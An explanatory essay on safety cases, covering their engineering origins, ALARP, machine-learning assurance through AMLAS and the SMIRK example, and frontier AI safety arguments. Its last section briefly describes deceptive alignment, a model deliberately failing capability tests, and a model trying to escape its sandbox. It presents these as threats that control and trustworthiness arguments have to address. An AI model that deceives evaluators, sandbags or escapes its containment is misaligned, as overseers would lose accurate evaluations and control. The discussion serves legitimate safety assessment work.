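# Safety cases for AI and critical systems, and the risk that they detach from engineering understanding

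## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator or purchaser requires one. Developers of advanced AI models now write them too. The term *assurance case* covers the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security or reliability. Supporters value safety cases because engineers who write one have to state why they believe a system is safe. Critics reply that a company can produce a complete and coherent document about a system that neither the company's engineers nor the regulator's staff understand.

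Definitions of a safety case vary little between industries. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) adopts this definition for its review of six British industries. Because the case must be comprehensible, an argument that its readers cannot follow falls short even if its conclusion is true.

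### The case and the report

The *safety case report* is the document that presents a safety case at a particular time. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, describes a hierarchy of documents at a typical nuclear site. The overall safety report at the top states the main claims and outlines the arguments for them. Below it are reports on single facilities, and below those are the calculations, test results, maintenance schedules and training records. ONR uses "safety case" for all of this documentation, while others use the phrase for the top report alone. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, mentions the distinction between case and report among the difficulties that researchers have found with the concept.

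A safety case report describes a plant at a particular date, so it goes out of date as the plant ages and its operator modifies it. ONR expects a safety case to begin in early design, when it consists mostly of intentions and claims, and to gain evidence through construction, operation and decommissioning. Licensees must also review their cases periodically, and ONR does not expect the interval to exceed ten years without a strong justification.

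### A worked example

Suppose that a country road, Mill Lane, crosses a single railway track. Detectors on the rails, 1,000 metres from the crossing on either side, start an automatic barrier when a train passes over them. The *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is a train running across a road that people use. The *risk* combines the likelihood of a collision with its severity. An engineer might argue for the barrier like this:

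The barrier is fully down before any train reaches the crossing. No train on this line exceeds 90 km/h, which is 25 metres per second, so a train takes at least 40 seconds to cover the 1,000 metres from the detector to the crossing. The barrier closes within 20 seconds of the detector's signal, based on a log of 400 timed closures. That leaves at least 20 seconds before the train arrives.

A *claim* is what the engineer asserts, *evidence* is the facts the reasoning rests on, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Context* specifies the place, equipment and use for which a claim holds. An *assumption* is a statement the engineer relies on without supporting it in the safety case. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, notes that an author may record an assumption because the matter is uncertain or because another party deals with it. Here, that party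 might be the railway's signalling department, if it controls train speeds.

Two notations are commonly used to draw such arguments: Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard. They would show the six parts as follows.

| Part | At Mill Lane | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The barrier is down before any train reaches the crossing | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
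| Context | Site drawing, with detectors 1,000 m away | Context (box with rounded ends) | Wording of the claim, or a note beside it |
| Argument | Compare the shortest travel time with the longest closing time | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded box) |
| Assumption | No train exceeds 90 km/h | Assumption (oval marked "A") | A further claim, left without support |
| Supporting claim | The barrier closes within 20 seconds | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
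| Evidence | Log of 400 timed closures | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |

In GSN, arrows with solid heads run down from the main claim to the strategy, from there to the supporting claim, and from that claim to the log. Arrows with hollow heads link the site drawing to the main claim and the speed assumption to the strategy. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), forbids loops, so that no claim can end up supporting itself. CAE has three basic kinds of node, and its arrows usually point up, from the evidence to the claim. An author who draws either diagram asserts that the lower parts are enough to establish the upper ones. The reader has to judge whether they are enough, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

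A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The machine-readable GSN vocabulary from the German research institute fortiss allows a defeater to challenge any element of the diagram. The Mill Lane argument has several possible defeaters. The engineer may have timed all 400 closures in summer, and frost could slow the barrier to 26 seconds. The railway may later raise the speed limit to 144 km/h, or 40 metres per second, which would cut the travel time to 25 seconds. The argument also doesn't show that the detectors register every train, and a missed train would not start the barrier.

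Someone also has to understand the argument as a whole, because an assessor who considered each doubt separately could find each tolerable and miss a collision that happens only when frost and faster trains combine. Frost alone leaves 14 seconds to spare, and faster trains alone leave 5. On a frosty morning after the speed limit has risen, the barrier is still moving when the train arrives.

### Goals, rules and "as low as reasonably practicable"

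A *prescriptive* regulator specifies what the operator must do to control a hazard. For Mill Lane, it might fix the closing time, the brightness of the warning lamps and the interval between inspections, and an inspector would check each item. A *goal-setting* regulator states the required result and lets the railway choose how to achieve it. The railway must then argue in a safety case that its choice achieves the result. Most conditions in a British nuclear site licence set goals, according to ONR, though the law also contains prescriptive duties such as fixed dose limits.

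Sujan and colleagues report the usual criticism that prescriptive regulation lets companies satisfy the rules bureaucratically without understanding their risks, and that fixed rules hold back industries where technology changes quickly. They also found that the move to goal-setting confused some companies, which needed detailed guidance from the regulator. When companies or regulators lacked experience, companies could produce overcomplicated, unfocused cases mainly to satisfy the regulator, so goal-setting alone does not prevent bureaucratic compliance.

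The usual goal in British safety law is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as essentially the same test. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case, in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has done enough only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

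*ALARP "at a glance"*, an explanation for staff of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Between these extremes, the comparison is weighted in favour of safety. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure when its cost, *C*, exceeds the value of its safety benefit, *B*. Under ALARP, the operator may refuse the measure only when *C* > *D* × *B*, where *D* is a disproportion factor greater than one.

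The law gives no value for *D*. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide of October 2025, repeats figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at a public inquiry: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. Suppose that a device to detect cars stuck on Mill Lane costs £500,000 and would avert harm worth £200,000. The railway may decline to buy it if the factor is two, which sets the limit at £400,000, but must buy it if the factor is ten, which raises the limit to £2 million. The result depends so heavily on the factor that it makes sense for ONR to treat the calculation as a supplement to a mainly qualitative judgement, in which the operator says what more it could do and why it should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

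Most cases don't require the calculation. Inspectors instead compare the operator's precautions with *relevant good practice*, meaning the controls that normally satisfy the law in similar circumstances. HSE expects operators to follow good practice or show that their alternative is at least as effective. This gives a goal-setting system some of the predictability of prescriptive rules. It helps least with new technology, where good practice may not exist and the operator may have to argue from first principles.

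Reducing a risk to ALARP does not eliminate it, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes follow. Whether a risk is ALARP is also a separate question from whether it is tolerable. ONR explains that an operator may have done everything reasonably practicable about a risk that is still unacceptably high, or may have neglected a cheap way to reduce a risk that is already small.

In November 2025, a UK government taskforce proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a broader test of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon links this proposal to a judge's description of the existing test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In the government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, if possible before the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory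 overhaul*, reported in September that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

### Who writes it and who answers for the risk

The *dutyholder*, the organisation legally responsible for safety, owns the safety case. Its engineers may write the case themselves or commission parts of it from contractors. Either way, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the dutyholder to understand the case, including its assumptions and limits, and to have the technical skill to act on work that others supply. ONR also expects the people who will use the case, such as operators and maintainers, to help prepare it. Since June 2026, ONR has asked dutyholders in its guidance to disclose where they used AI to draft or compile a case.

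*Assessors*, who did not write the case, then examine and challenge it. They may work for the company, an independent firm or the regulator. ONR's inspectors sample a case in proportion to the risk rather than checking every page. A regulator or purchaser, depending on the industry, either accepts the case or withholds permission to proceed.

The dutyholder keeps the duty after a regulator accepts the safety case. It also remains responsible for the *residual risk*, which is the risk left after all the precautions. If there is a dispute, a court may have to decide whether the dutyholder did enough, so the dutyholder must still be able to defend its own argument after the regulator has approved it.

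### Origins

Habli and colleagues trace explicit safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Other accounts begin in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, under which British nuclear sites still hold their licences. Other industries then adopted the practice in response to accidents. The release of toxic chemicals at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to legislation on major hazards in the chemical industry, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to a formal requirement for safety cases offshore. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996 and later extended the requirement across ships, aircraft and land systems.

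For much of this history, engineers had no agreed way to set out a safety argument. In the 1990s, researchers found one in the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had argued in 1958 that everyday reasoning has a richer structure than formal logic captures. In Toulmin's model, a *warrant* is a general rule that justifies inferring a claim from data, and a *rebuttal* is a condition under which that inference fails. At Mill Lane, the closure log provides the data, the comparison of times provides the warrant, and frost is a rebuttal. Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, built on this model in the methods that accompany GSN and CAE. Both groups also insisted that engineers develop the safety case alongside the design, not after it.

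### What a safety case is for

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, held that a safety case should above all assure the operator that it has dealt with its risks systematically, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. In a later rail inquiry, which ONR quotes, he wanted such regimes to make people "think as actively as they can" about ways of reducing risk. On this view, most of the benefit comes when engineers building the argument discover that they cannot support an assumption they had made.

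A safety case also informs decisions. Managers use it to decide whether to start, change or stop an operation, and regulators use it to decide whether to permit one. For this purpose the case has to show its own weak points, and ONR asks for a balanced account that identifies uncertainty and possible flaws in the design. The case also shows compliance, since the law requires nuclear licensees to produce an adequate one. Finally, it assigns responsibility. Habli and colleagues repeat seven benefits that an earlier review collected from the literature, including a clearer allocation of responsibility and a practical way to establish due diligence.

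Habli and colleagues asked whether safety cases can do all these things at once, and found little serious research on whether the effort improves safety more than spending the same money elsewhere would. In March 2026 the UK government complained that nuclear safety cases are excessively detailed and serve as compliance tools. It wants concise ones that dutyholders own and understand. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since shortened its guidance, which reprints the failings an inquiry found in the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft lost in 2006. The regulator said the revision would help industry write clearer and more proportionate arguments (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). Sujan and colleagues recommended that healthcare use safety cases to set out risks, not as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety.

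The conflict arises even at Mill Lane. An engineer who uses the case to think will want to state plainly that nobody has shown the detectors to be reliable. But that statement may delay the crossing's opening if it appears in a report that a regulator must accept first, and a lawyer may read it as an admission after a collision.

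## How is a safety case built for a system that contains machine learning?

Engineers of conventional safety equipment write a specification, design parts to meet it and test the parts against it, and their safety case follows the same steps. In *machine learning*, a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs match a set of examples. The safety case cannot follow the same steps, because nobody writes the rules that the finished program, the *model*, applies.

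Suppose the railway at Mill Lane replaces the detectors on its rails with a camera and a model that recognises trains. An engineer can specify that the model must detect every approaching train, but cannot write down what a train looks like at dusk, in fog or half hidden by a hedge. So the engineer collects thousands of pictures, labels each one "train" or "no train" and trains the model on them. These pictures now form much of the specification. If none of them shows a train in snow, the model has not been trained to recognise one, even though nobody decided to leave snow out and no document records the omission.

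Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap". They note that developers prefer to leave requirements implicit in the data. This works for common situations, but accidents are rare, so the data contain few examples of them.

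The design step also changes, because engineers can trace a requirement in ordinary software to the lines of code that implement it, but cannot trace one to a neural network's parameters in the same way. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks. They write mainly about generative AI, whose developers discover many of its abilities only after training, but the parameters of smaller image-recognition models are also hard to interpret.

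Testing is still useful, but engineers learn less from it. If the Mill Lane barrier closes slowly in frost, a technician can find the stiff bearing and replace it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that when a model fails a test, it is hard to know what to change. Test scores also measure accuracy, not risk. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but each counts as one error.

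### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It is guidance with no legal force, and it deals mainly with models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. Engineers carry out its six stages alongside development and return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation.

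| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model's measurable requirements correctly express the assigned ones | Results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Justification of the data requirements, log of how the team produced the data, validation results |
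| 4. Training | The developers produced the model in an adequate way | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on data that played no part in its development | Independent test results or mathematical proofs, log of the verification |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its assigned requirements inside the working system | Tests in realistic scenarios, log of predicted errors |

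Scoping begins with the hazards of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that must identify people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. If the car has a second, independent sensor, the engineers may be able to set less strict requirements for the model. If they rely on a human to catch its mistakes, they must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much. An engineer therefore needs to know how a wrong output could lead to an injury and what could prevent it. AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the wider safety case, so a mistake in them can go undetected through all six stages.

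In the second stage, the team turns "identify people" into numerical requirements. One example in the guidance is that the model shall detect a person with an accuracy of at least 93%. The team also sets *robustness* requirements, which state the variations in conditions such as lighting and pose that the model must handle.

A figure like 93% means little until the engineer knows how the failures are distributed. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and the car takes five images before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person five times is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. But if a model with the same 93% score fails every time on people in dark coats, and they make up 7% of pedestrians, it misses 7 in every 100 people in all five images.

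In the third stage, the team specifies data that are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant to the place of use. Hawkins and colleagues show how to check completeness for a model that reads road signs. Combining 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations, and counting the pictures of each shows which combinations are missing. The check covers only the dimensions that someone thought of, so the engineer has to know the roads well enough to include others that matter, such as graffiti. As a warning about balance, the guidance cites a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

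Developers usually train many candidate models and choose one, which involves trade-offs. For example, a model that misses fewer urgent cases of eye disease may raise more false alarms. The development log should explain these decisions, because an engineer defending the chosen model has to know which errors the team accepted in order to avoid others.

People other than the developers then verify the model by looking for realistic ways to make it fail. They keep their data from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the particular failures in it and not the general weakness. Some teams also prove properties of a model mathematically. But an engineer can learn little about how the model behaves in rain from a proof that its output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Anyone who relies on a test or proof has to be able to work out which conditions on the road it covers.

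In the last stage, engineers install the model in the system, test the combination and arrange to monitor their assumptions during use. If they verified a pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. This works only if the engineers know which assumptions the earlier evidence depends on and whether the driver will be ready to take over.

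### A worked case: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole of AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that they built for a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and all 34 items that AMLAS calls for, which makes SMIRK unusually easy to check. SMIRK illustrates the method, but its results don't show what current cars can do, because it is a prototype that its makers say nobody should ever use in a real vehicle.

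SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters draws a box around anything in the camera image that it identifies as a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the object passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

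The operating conditions were kept as easy as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, known as "ghost braking", which can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing to prevent it. The safety case therefore requires SMIRK to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and derives numerical limits from this requirement. An independent company in the project then tested the networks on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not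 used.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With resemblance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as specified, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

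The first two rows give shares of all images, including some with no pedestrian. SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process ten images per second, and the slowest image in system tests took 52 milliseconds, equivalent to about 19 images per second. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

The fourth row does not support that conclusion. The specification requires that SMIRK miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of five-image runs. That allows failure in 1% of runs, but the tables of results use a limit of 3%. The complete system failed in 2.3% of runs, which meets the limit in the tables but not the one in the specification. The paper still reports success, although the team had formally inspected its requirements and handed verification to a separate company. The two limits are worded differently,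 so a reader would have to convert one into the form of the other to notice the discrepancy.

The 93% limit comes from the example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues write that they confirmed it for SMIRK in a feasibility study and in system tests. Such tests can show that a model reaches 93%, but someone still has to argue that 93% is enough.

Without the resemblance check, the detector produced twice as many false detections as the limit allowed, about half of them pyramids and half children. The check uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar things less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects any object whose rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The check eliminated every false detection of a simple shape, but it also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from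 165 to 2,927.

The pedestrians in the test images were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. In the paper's breakdown by type of pedestrian, the worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. With the check in place, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of the images that showed him, about 30 times the rate for the woman. The training images showed two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the autoencoder had probably learned to treat a construction worker as something other than a pedestrian, though Borg and colleagues do not discuss this explanation.

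One simulated figure is not evidence about real road workers, and SMIRK braked correctly in all four of the main system tests that included that figure. But once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object permanently, so one mistaken rejection is enough to prevent braking. An engineer might defend the trade-off by arguing that a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't undo ghost braking. To argue this, the engineer has to know that the trade-off exists and that it depends on an attentive driver.

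The system test results need similarly careful reading. The tests used 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and direction, chosen to cover every pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. This counts as a pass because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. That is reasonable for a test of detection, but a manager who saw only "25 out of 25" could easily think nobody was hit.

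Even "detection" has a technical meaning here. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover together. A box drawn too small around a real pedestrian can therefore count as a false detection, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with this definition and recommend training project staff in it.

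The authors acknowledge other limits. Programmers had to add every object to the simulated landscape, so the model met very few kinds of object other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes shared a cruder one. The study did not systematically examine how the argument would carry over to a real car. The industrial partners were also so worried about liability that the project removed most records of which partner had contributed what, and the authors accept that this compromise weakens their work.

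### From the component to the system

A team could complete all six stages of AMLAS for a component that should not be in the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) links the component's safety case to arguments about the system around it and the people it affects. BIG stands for balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting social and technical claims) and grounded (building on established safety engineering).

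The top-level argument is an ethical one, that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared among everyone affected. One of its supporting claims is that no group bears the risk without any benefit. The ethical argument rests on a system argument that the whole system is safe, both in its intended conditions and outside them. The system argument rests in turn on arguments about the AI models. AMLAS provides the pattern for those arguments when a model is built for one purpose. General-purpose models have a separate pattern, and the next section covers how their developers argue for safety.

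SMIRK shows why the upper levels matter. At the component level, a 3.2% miss rate is within the limit, so the argument needs nothing further. The ethical argument would require someone to decide whether road workers may bear nearly all of the extra misses so that drivers experience less ghost braking.

The system argument also covers requirements that no model can meet alone. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. The service must find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, and must alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. Better training may help with the first requirement, but if the satellite passes overhead only twice a day, the service will fail the second however good the network is.

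A medical example follows a hazard into the mathematics of training. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with drugs called vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Suddenly changing the dose can make blood pressure dangerously high or low. Researchers had used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns which choices lead to rewards, to train a model that recommends doses. It recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made changes that large in 3% of the same cases.

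The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ × max(|*change in dose*| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows steadily beyond that, and the researchers set its weight, λ. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases. An assessor can trace the penalty term in the training formula back to an injury to a patient, the kind of connection the BIG argument is meant to preserve. The model became less abrupt, but the comparison doesn't show that patients would do better, and a clinician still has to judge whether 0.75 is the right boundary for a given patient.

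Some hazards are visible only to people who know how the work is done in practice. Hospital procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that refuses to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but delay the treatment, and an engineer who had read only the procedure would not see the problem.

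BIG is still a template. Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with different systems but do not work through a complete case, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems. They also acknowledge that engineers have few practical methods for turning ethical principles into testable requirements.

### Who requires such a case

Regulators of self-driving vehicles made safety cases central to their rules in 2026. On 24 June, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems in two instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation under which authorities approve vehicle types (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation requires a manufacturer to document a safety case, run a safety management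 system, test in simulation and on tracks and roads, and report on its vehicles once they are in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts of these rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs. An approval authority therefore needs staff who can judge an argument like SMIRK's, including the difference between 1% and 3%. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

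California requires applicants to submit a safety case for their autonomous vehicles and to complete a minimum number of test miles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, which Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes as more rigorous on permits, safety cases and reporting. The safety case must be structured and cover hardware, software and readiness to operate. The minimum at each phase of testing is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The mileage alone could not show that a vehicle is safe. If a car completed 50,000 miles without a crash, and the chance of a crash was the same in every mile, an engineer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one crash per 17,000 miles.

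British defence has long required safety cases, and the requirement is not specific to AI. The definition in the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which Habli and colleagues quote in the BIG paper, covers any system in "a specific operating environment", including a military vehicle that recognises obstacles with a neural network. They also report that standards and guidelines on safety cases in health care have already prompted studies of clinical AI, including work on who is liable when an AI tool contributes to a misdiagnosis.

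## How do developers of frontier AI argue that their models are safe?

The engineers who built SMIRK knew exactly what it was for, so they could derive its safety requirements from its hazards. *Frontier AI* means general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. People use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so its developer cannot list every use in advance or analyse the hazards of each. Developers have therefore mostly started with a few catastrophic outcomes, such as a major cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, and argued that the model will not cause them.

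### Unable, prevented or trusted

Two papers from 2024 shaped this kind of argument. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into types. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. They also urged governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

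An *inability* argument holds that the model could not cause the catastrophe even if it, or the person using it, tried. This is the simplest argument to make because developers don't have to show that the model's goals are benign or that any safeguard works, but it stops holding as models become more capable.

In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track the model's actions, and *sandboxes*, which are isolated computing environments. The developer has to specify which threats the safeguards are meant to stop, and test them against each one. For example, a filter that stops malicious users may not stop a model from trying to escape its sandbox.

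A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the model could cause harm but will not, because it has no tendency to. The evidence for this is the hardest to obtain. In *deceptive alignment*, a model with aims its developers did not intend keeps those aims by behaving well during testing. Developers therefore cannot use good behaviour in a test to distinguish a trustworthy model from a deceptive one.

Clymer and colleagues add another type of argument, *deference*, for much more powerful systems. Developers would rely on the judgement of AI advisers they had shown to be credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to combine these types of argument, for example by arguing that a model cannot design a weapon and that filters stop it from helping with smaller crimes.

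### From "failed our tests" to "cannot"

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues developed an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They used Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation to break the main claim down step by step until they reached test results. An invented example shows the steps and one way each could fail.

| Step | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
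| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack | Nobody has defined "unacceptable" |
| Risk model | An untrained criminal uses the model to break into a water company's network | The developer has overlooked another route to harm |
| Proxy task | Find a flaw in a server on a practice network and use it to take control | The criminal can succeed without this skill |
| Test setting | The model has a command line, a search tool and 100 attempts | Attackers have better tools and more attempts |
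| Result | The model fails every time | The model failed on purpose |

A *risk model* describes the steps by which the AI model could lead to the harm, and who takes each one. A *proxy task* is a safe exercise that stands in for some of those steps, because the developer cannot, for example, attack a real water company.

The argument then depends on two conditional statements. If the model could help with the real attack (H), it could do the proxy task (P). If it could do the proxy task, it would pass the test (T). It did not pass:

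H → P, P → T, not T; therefore not H.

This reasoning is valid, so an assessor can focus on whether the two conditionals are true and whether the risk models include every serious route to harm.

The first conditional is false if the criminal can carry out the attack without the proxy task. For example, the model might write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password, so the criminal would not need a flaw in the server. Every version of the attack should require the proxy task, and the task should be no harder than the real attack. Testing the model alone can also miss what it could achieve with a person who corrects its mistakes.

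The second conditional is false if the test does not bring out what the model can do. Testers call the effort to bring it out *elicitation*, and it can include giving the model tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Attackers may try harder than testers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail every time in a test of 100 attempts, but a criminal who runs it 1,000 times will more likely than not succeed. The model may also recognise the test and fail deliberately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility under "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

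For some of the strongest models, developers can no longer make the inability argument about cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to argue from safeguards or trust. The inability argument still works for weaker models, but a developer who relies on it needs a replacement ready before the model's successor passes the capability tests.

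### A borrowed name

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier developers have borrowed the safety case from engineering without the method that goes with it. All three work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation originated, and Habli co-wrote the BIG argument. They point out that both 2024 papers justified safety cases by their long use in industries such as nuclear power. That record supports using safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt the techniques behind it.

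Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Aircraft engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are only one part of the argument. Frontier AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue for its release because testing found nothing alarming. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, although they thought developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. A safety case that starts at release cannot influence whether the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data or uses an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

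How much a model's training history matters depends on the type of argument. If a model really cannot help anyone attack a water company, how its developers trained it makes no difference to that risk. The history matters a great deal for a trustworthiness argument, because a deceptive model could pass every final test. The developer would then need other evidence, such as a record of which behaviour the training rewarded.

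*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, implied that arguments from organisational culture are relevant only to systems of low capability. Feakins and colleagues at York disagree. They suggest that the opposite may be true, because a company that runs a powerful and opaque system depends more heavily on careful staff.

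Another complaint concerns claim C2.2 of the cyber template, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence to this claim without an argument. Goal Structuring Notation allows an author to connect a claim directly to evidence, as in the Mill Lane example, and the York researchers' own diagram does this for its lowest claims, so the layout alone is not a serious fault. But the Mill Lane log shows how quickly the barrier closes, whereas a set of failed tests does not by itself show that there is "no risk". To supply the missing argument, an author would have to defend both conditionals, and would probably end up making a weaker claim.

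#### The argument they draw instead

Feakins and colleagues begin with a risk assessment. Developers identify the events that could cause harm, eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record what remains. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case presents the results of this work.

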